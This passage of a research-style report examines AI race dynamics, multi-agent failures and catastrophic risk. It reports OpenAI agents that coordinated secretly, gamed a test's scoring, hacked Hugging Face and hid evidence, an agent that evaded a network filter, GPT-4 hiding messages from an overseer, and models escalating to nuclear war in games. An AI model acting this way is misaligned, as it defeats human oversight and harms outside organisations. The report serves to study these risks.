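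The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 per cent in one regression (*p* = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). In a similar regression that left out first-round choices, the increase was 27 per cent (*p* = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. A simpler regression that averaged over these situations found, if anything, slightly more Unsafe choices by players in the lead.

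The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing the technology alone. Each race had only two players, so the results don't show what would happen with a third. And people playing for £2 may behave quite differently from a company's board or a government. The experiment does suggest that people are more careful when their rivals are careful too. If that is also true of AI companies, one company's decision to cut corners could lead others to do the same, even if they would have preferred to be careful.

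### Policies and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of stronger models. Under earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

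This resembles the leader's rule in Armstrong's model, where a team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. It is direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, even at a company that had made such commitments central to its public identity. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic then did, because a policy doesn't show how carefully a company tests its next model. A company that wanted to move faster for commercial reasons could also cite its rivals as the reason.

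Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training. In August, a month after its models broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. After its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

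OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was pausing all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

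These pauses count against the idea that no company can slow down while its rivals keep going, but they were a fairly easy test of it. Each followed a visible failure that threatened the company's own reputation and legal position, much like the private setback in the experiment. The August pauses lasted weeks, and the two companies paused close together, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. A harder test would be a company that stopped for many months because of a danger its rivals did not see or believe in.

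### How specialists rate the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 per cent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before.

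"Catastrophic" included outcomes far less severe than human extinction, such as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single very destructive hurricane can cause. The experts also rated only the risks they knew well, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular answers.

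The experts gave a second set of estimates for a world in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to 7 per cent. The drop in percentage points was about the same as for dangerous capabilities, which started higher and ended at 12 per cent. But the scenario assumes that organisations take precautions, and the danger of a race is that they won't. It is therefore unclear whether the experts thought competition was relatively easy to manage with modest measures, or were imagining a world where somebody had already restrained it.

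### The case for racing

Some people accept that a race is dangerous and conclude that the most careful party should try to win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard for a "healthy lead". According to Rendall and colleagues, he thought the country could then use part of that lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

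Armstrong's model gives this argument some support. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the effort to get ahead also raises enmity to 1, safety falls back to 0.4. The leader in the model also uses all of its margin for safety, which a real government or company might not do.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it first, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that AGI could bring great benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that it is better to have them sooner. They also argue that alignment researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to help with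 the work, so slower development would slow safety research. Finally, they argue that AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

If all this is right, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower each party's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race.

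Alignment would deal with only one of the feared catastrophes. A perfectly obedient AI could still serve a tyrant, or give a frightened rival a reason to launch a preventive attack. Rapid change could also overwhelm institutions, and competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. Laws, treaties and customs are the main protection against several of these dangers, but they take time to develop, and a race would leave less of it.

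They also think a race would weaken alignment research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind. A leader with a large margin could stop and stay ahead, as supporters of racing might reply, but it would have to recognise the right moment while its rivals were catching up.

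These costs alone do not remove the incentive to race. With the payoff for a joint race at 1, racing is still better than holding back, whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Holding back would be better in at least one of these cases if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3, or if a joint race were worse than losing. A joint race could be that bad if it carried a serious risk of human extinction, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but do not include in their payoffs.

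They do argue that the prize is smaller than supporters think. A party may need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate the others. Leads of that size are hard to keep, because a rival can copy a model's outputs, steal the model or sabotage the data centres training its successor. They report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of security, while stopping a determined state would take the fifth. If the prize for racing alone fell below 3, both a joint pause and a joint race would be stable, as can happen in Roussel and colleagues' model.

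Rendall and colleagues object specifically to the leader Aschenbrenner had in mind, the United States. His plan requires the country to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also requires a government that would use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has made "global AI dominance" its aim.

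The argument that a careful party should try to lead seems strongest for one that already has a large lead and has bound itself to use it for safety. As general advice it is self-defeating, because nearly every competitor believes it is the responsible one. If they all speed up for that reason, none of them gains the lead that was supposed to allow time for extra care.

### Whether it is an arms race

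Many American politicians and executives describe competition with China as an AI race, and President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to build it first. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

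Public statements are limited evidence about a government that could keep such a programme secret. OpenAI and Anthropic are also in a commercial race for customers, staff and investment, whatever Beijing intends, and that can be enough to make a company lower its safety standards. The term "arms race" adds the claim that states are competing for military power and that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. It also suggests that winning makes a country safer, which may be false if the winner cannot control what it has built.

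Describing AI development as a race could make a race more likely. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. This is a real possibility wherever a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing will start to race, which gives its rival a good reason to do the same.

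## When rival parties' AI systems interact

Even a developer that takes its time over safety usually tests its system in isolation. Once rivals use their systems in the same market, network or crisis, the systems react to one another and may together do things that no test of a single system would reveal.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) mentions a harmless case from 2011, when two sellers on Amazon let simple programs set the price of the same biology textbook. Each program kept adjusting its price in response to the other's, and both prices reached $24 million. This can happen if one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more. Each round of changes then multiplies both prices by about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds. Testing either program against a fixed price would not reveal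 the problem.

Small errors can also build up as one system passes information to another. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each version. It got about 96 per cent right at first, but under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the answers that were still right, which might seem acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. Government analysts who read AI summaries of AI summaries of a rival's statements could have the same problem.

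### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures between AI agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. This definition covers overfishing as well as war. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

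To test miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The first learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the second to the left. Each copy had learned its rule correctly, but the rule was safe only if everyone else followed it too. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

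Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents must act in a split second or cannot communicate with each other. Military drones from two rival states could easily meet in those conditions, and they might collide even if neither government wanted it.

As an example of conflict, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models in GovSim, a set of simulations in which models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. A collapse can start when one agent takes too much. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the boats leave doubles each month, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one takes 20, only 40 tonnes remain, and the stock recovers to just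 80. If all five try to take 20 tonnes the next month, they empty the lake.

The experiment dates from 2024, so the 54 per cent figure is a poor guide to current models. But Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable AI could make conflict and collusion worse, because both stem from the agents' incentives.

One case cited as an example of collusion is the German petrol market, where pricing software spread widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) had to infer from price patterns which stations used it. They found that it raised margins by 9 per cent at stations with at least one competitor. In markets with only two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. A regulator who tested one station's software alone would have missed this effect.

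Rivals' AI systems might likewise start cooperating without their owners arranging it. This would be welcome if the systems left each other's power grids alone, but dangerous if one AI was supposed to monitor another. Motwani and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could hide a message from an equally capable overseer in 26 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. The rate rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

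Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Hidden information and unenforceable promises cause problems between AI systems for much the same reasons as between governments. Software might partly solve these problems, for example by letting two systems inspect each other's code before making a deal, but most research on this is still theoretical. Rivalry can also shape the systems, because a developer that keeps whichever agent does best against competitors may select for deception. In one experiment, an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the market.

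Two further conditions seem especially important for AI. Agents can react to one another much faster than people can follow, and many parties may rely on the same underlying model.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time on the previous day. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the trigger was a large sale by a mutual fund company seeking to protect itself against falling share prices.

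At 2:32 p.m., the company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It targeted sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

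Fast traders' trades with one another raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. For instance, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600 in the minute after that.

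At 2:45:28, the exchange that listed the contracts automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the contracts began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, but most had recovered by about 3 p.m.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found that high-frequency trading programs did not start it but contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances. US prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash by placing orders he did not intend to fill.

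Rival cyber systems could enter a similar loop. Suppose A's system blocks traffic it classifies as an attack. B's system classifies the block as an attack on B and shuts off something A depends on, and A's system responds again. This could go on for many rounds before anyone on either side read the first alert. Both sides would have a reason to automate their responses, because a party that waits for human approval may be too late to stop a real attack.

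The 2010 flash crash ended because an exchange could pause trading for everyone, but rival states have no such authority above them. A state can pause only its own systems, and a rival might take advantage of the pause. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards, but states could not reverse the destruction of a power station in the same way.

Other differences make runaway military escalation less likely. Ships and troops move far more slowly than prices, which gives people time to intervene. Trading firms let their programs act without human approval, while the United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Many cyberattacks take weeks to prepare, so a system may have few ready to launch in response. The flash crash therefore seems most relevant to automated cyber defences that can cut off traffic or disable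 equipment by themselves.

Chaotic behaviour, like that in the many-player games Sanders and colleagues studied, would be harder to predict or stop than a simple loop. But Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of it among the most advanced AI systems.

### Language models as national leaders

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight invented rival countries in simulations. They tested five models, using copies of a single model for all eight countries in each simulation. All five models showed some escalation, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. The experiment did not show what happens when rivals use different AI systems.

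Payne (2026) tested this with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. Each game simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash playing each leader. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score but did not show the models the scores. Concessions had negative scores. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850, while full nuclear war scored 1,000. Occasionally, the simulation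 replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and only that model was told it was an accident.

The wins in this table leave out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of all its games in which it reached 450 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

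No model chose a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time. At least one side reached a score of 450 in 95 per cent of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count seems to include threats that scored 850, so models may have actually used nuclear weapons in fewer games.

Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents turned its less extreme choices, scored at 725 and 950, into all-out attacks.

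GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest scores was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Opponents that predicted restraint were badly wrong in some of the games with deadlines. In one, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's earlier false alarms might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat.

The deadlines may not have caused this change. If they made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses would divide this unevenly between the two kinds of game about 6 per cent of the time by chance. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

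The opponent may matter as much as the situation. Three different pairs played a scenario in which a state's credibility with its allies was at stake:

| Players | Highest score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125 | 40 turns |

Each row describes one game, so the differences could be due to luck. If the differences are real, testers would need to try each model against many others. Ten models form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and every new version adds more. None of Payne's games had a third player, so they cannot show whether a third AI system would calm a crisis or make it worse.

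### What the games can predict

The models played roles that encouraged boldness. The instructions gave one of the two leaders a reputation for unpredictability, and one scenario included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Some of what looks like a model's character may therefore come from its role. The models were also prompted to compete for victory in a fictional crisis, where a nuclear strike killed no real people. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model advising a real government would have different instructions, and officials could reject its advice.

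Some evidence suggests that models behave consistently across games. In an earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), models made nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when doing so badly hurt their results, and Claude adapted flexibly. Payne sees similar patterns in the nuclear games, although those used newer models.

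Other results fit less well. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of copies of the same model play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. The Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60 per cent. Yet in Payne's games a later version of Claude reached the tactical nuclear threshold more often than either rival, which someone who had judged Claude the most peaceful model from the first experiment would not have expected.

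Games are therefore more useful for finding conditions in which restraint can fail than for estimating how often it will fail in real use. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is a good reason to test any AI military adviser under time pressure, but we can't infer from it how likely the adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026 provide evidence from outside a game. Each agent was supposed to take a cyber skills test alone, but they found a way to communicate and coordinated the attack over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of that research organisation and a contractor for Redwood Research, describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board.

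In *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, Shivam reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. They shared tools and findings and divided large problems into smaller ones. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those posted while it was active, and agents that received work often passed parts of it on. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent. The agents had first aimed to cheat a test's automatic scoring, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that.

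InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved alone. A test of one isolated agent could therefore have missed both the group's abilities and how its aims changed. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that agents tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions. Such concealment would make it even harder to find out whose agents were responsible for a crisis like the invented blackout.

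All these agents belonged to one developer and faced similar tasks, so the incident is only indirect evidence about rivals. Agents from rival parties would have different instructions and more reason to distrust one another's messages. They might still cooperate against a common obstacle, such as a monitoring system that limited both groups, but the incident does not show that they would. Hundreds of agents did organise themselves without orders from their developer, so if two rivals each deployed that many, forecasters would need to consider how each group might organise itself as well as what its owner wanted.

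### One model behind many parties

Few companies can afford to train the strongest models, so many parties' agents may run on the same ones. The United States and China would probably not choose the same model for their most sensitive work, but smaller parties could easily download the same open-weight model. Different models may also share flaws if developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs.

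A shared model could make a rival more predictable, because a government could study its own copy to learn how its rival's copy is likely to react. Hammond and colleagues also describe an argument that similar agents should find it easier to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperation is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

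Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Critics object that an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so the agent still does better by defecting, whatever the copy does.

Copies of the same model did not reliably cooperate in Payne's nuclear games either. The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, but the two copies of Claude had used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended in the seventh. These were single games in different scenarios, but they suggest that rivals using the same model could both be aggressive as easily as they could both be restrained.

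Shared models can also make mistakes coincide. Suppose two rivals' warning systems each mistake a harmless event for an attack 1 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, both systems misjudge the same event once in 10,000 times. If half of each system's mistakes come from a flaw they share, both misjudge it about once in 200 times, fifty times as often. When only one system raises a false alarm, the other side may stay calm long enough to explain what happened, but when both do, each government may see the other preparing for war and take this as confirmation of an attack.

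An attacker could exploit a shared flaw too. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that one manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. If each affected agent passes the image to one new agent per round, it reaches a million agents in about 20 rounds. A party that runs the same model as its rivals can search its own copy for such weaknesses without anyone else seeing.

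Hammond and colleagues suggest using more varied models and introducing updates gradually. Varied models are less likely to fail together, but they may coordinate less well, as the two copies with different driving rules did. Rivals could reduce that problem by agreeing on a few rules, such as which way their drones turn to avoid a collision, while still using different models.

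## The risk from the least careful holder

Some catastrophes need only one party, unlike wars, races and runaway loops between AI systems. A single group could release an engineered pathogen. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that one state losing control of its AI endangers every other state too.

Suppose each of N holders has a probability *p* of causing such a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. A year passes safely only if all N avoid it, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

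1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p*, each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 2.0 per cent with two holders, 9.6 per cent with ten and 39.5 per cent with fifty. With ten holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 63 per cent.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and holders' risks may be neither equal nor independent. The table compares the simple case with two others. In one, each holder has a 0.5 per cent risk of its own, and a shared flaw has a 0.5 per cent chance of making them all fail in the same year. In the other, every holder after the first is twice as risky.

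| Holders | 1% each, independent | Half the risk from a shared flaw | First at 1%, the rest at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.6% | 63.2% |

When one failure is enough for a catastrophe, a shared flaw lowers the chance of a catastrophe in any given year, because it concentrates the failures in the same years and leaves more years with none. In the earlier example of two warning systems, a shared flaw made simultaneous false alarms more likely. Here too, systems with a shared flaw are more likely to fail together, and a year in which fifty fail could be much worse than a year in which one does.

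Newcomers may well be less careful than the first holders. A group that downloads a model can remove its safeguards and may have no safety staff. But newcomers can copy precautions that the first holders had to work out. If the first holder posed a 1 per cent risk and each new holder posed half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent however many holders there were.

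One careless holder can account for nearly all the danger. If nine holders each have a 0.1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a tenth holder has a 10 per cent risk, the overall chance of a catastrophe that year is 10.8 per cent. Making the nine perfectly safe would reduce it only to 10 per cent, while removing the tenth holder would reduce it to 0.9 per cent.

### Malice, accident and misjudgement

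A holder can cause a catastrophe on purpose, by accident, or through a decision it sincerely believes is for the best.

A deliberate attack requires someone both able and willing to carry it out. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the examples of al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. It also describes a 1954 accident, in which American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with a force of 4 to 8 megatons. The force was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

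Honest misjudgement is harder to guard against, because background checks and better engineering do little to stop a competent party with good intentions. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but did not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

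### The most optimistic party decides

Austin's rabbits are one of the cases in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects them all. Even if all of them want what is best for everyone, the party with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides for the rest.

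Suppose several AI developers each have a similar model and must decide whether to publish its weights. Publication has the same true value, V, whoever does it. Each developer's estimate is V plus a random error, and each publishes if its estimate is above zero. Let V be −1, so that publication would do harm, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer then publishes by mistake if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. The estimates are right on average, but the weights are published if even the highest estimate is above zero. The formula for at least one catastrophe therefore gives a 29 per cent chance of publication with two developers, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten.

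Developers who know about this problem can demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With four parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 50 to 9 per cent. If publication were beneficial, with V at +1, somebody would still publish 94 per cent of the time. A binding majority vote among five developers would also reduce the risk, cutting the chance of the harmful publication from 58 to 3 per cent.

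Scientists have cooperated in this way before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for the work.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the belief that the curse affects all agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that sufficiently rational parties can avoid it without talking to one another. To set the right threshold, though, a party needs a rough idea of how many others face the same choice, which is hard to know when some holders are hidden. It must also be willing to give up whatever it would gain by acting. The theoretical model leaves out self-interest, but a company may have commercial reasons to release an AI model.

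Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act alone. It cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues add that successful dissent may be easier to remember than failed dissent, and that past societies may have had too much conformity for other reasons. The historical argument is least convincing for irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, because a single bad case could outweigh many good ones.

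If only parties able to act can vote, the vote excludes any that chose not to develop the technology because they thought it too dangerous. Among AI developers, such a vote would probably favour the optimists.

### If mass destruction became easy

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

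- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over ten years.

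His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if hardly anybody wanted to destroy a city, some people would. Suppose one person in ten million would release a pathogen capable of killing billions. If 1,000 people were able to, the chance that at least one of them would do it is 0.01 per cent. If ten million were able to, the chance is 63 per cent.

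The damage from each attack matters as much as how easy the attack is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Some of the other vulnerabilities he describes do not require many holders or any malice. A technology could give states such a large advantage from striking first that ordinary leaders would be tempted to attack. It could reward millions of people for doing slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster. It could also carry a hidden risk that even well-coordinated parties would miss.

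No amount of time without a disaster could refute the hypothesis, since the next technology invented could always be the one that causes it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, AI may not be one of the technologies that would cause such a disaster. A vulnerability can also disappear if protection against it becomes cheap enough, so the danger depends partly on whether defenders can respond quickly enough.

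### Whether defenders can catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both become more capable. Their model of cyberattacks starts with software that contains F flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker is left with an average of

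A × (F − D)/F

flaws that it can use. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. The last column below extends the formula to five attackers who search separately.

| Flaws each party finds | Usable flaws, one attacker | Usable flaws, five attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides usually find different flaws. They eventually help the defender, because by then it has missed few flaws. Extra attackers make the middle period more dangerous but do not change the final result.

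Real defenders are worse off than those in the model. They may know about a flaw long before every customer has installed the repair, and programmers keep adding new flaws. But spreading the same AI tools could help defenders. If attackers and defenders search with the same AI model, they may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender.

The shift towards defence also requires that a defender can cover every possible route of attack, which seems unlikely in missile defence, for instance. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is 25 out of 100 or 250 out of 1,000, so more missiles reach the ship when both sides build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research. There is no obvious reason to expect the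 cyber result to apply to such attacks, because immune systems can't be patched the way software can.

An advantage for attackers may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when the attacker's advantage is intermediate, because they need large arsenals to keep the peace and any war is large. A greater advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive. Shorter wars offer little protection when a lone attacker can cause a catastrophe, because that damage does not depend on how long two armies fight.

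### More suspects for every attack

The threat of retaliation is weaker when the victim cannot tell who attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and whose imperfect evidence may lead it to miss an attack, falsely detect one, or blame the wrong party. The defender gains from punishing the guilty party but loses from punishing an innocent one.

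Suppose the gain and the loss are equal, so the defender retaliates only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. Evidence points to party B, and such evidence is four times as likely if B is guilty as if someone else is. If N suspects were equally likely before the evidence, the probability that B did it is now 4/(N + 3).

| Suspects | Probability that B is guilty |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 50% |
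| 10 | 31% |

The same evidence that justifies retaliation when there are two suspects is too weak when there are five or more.

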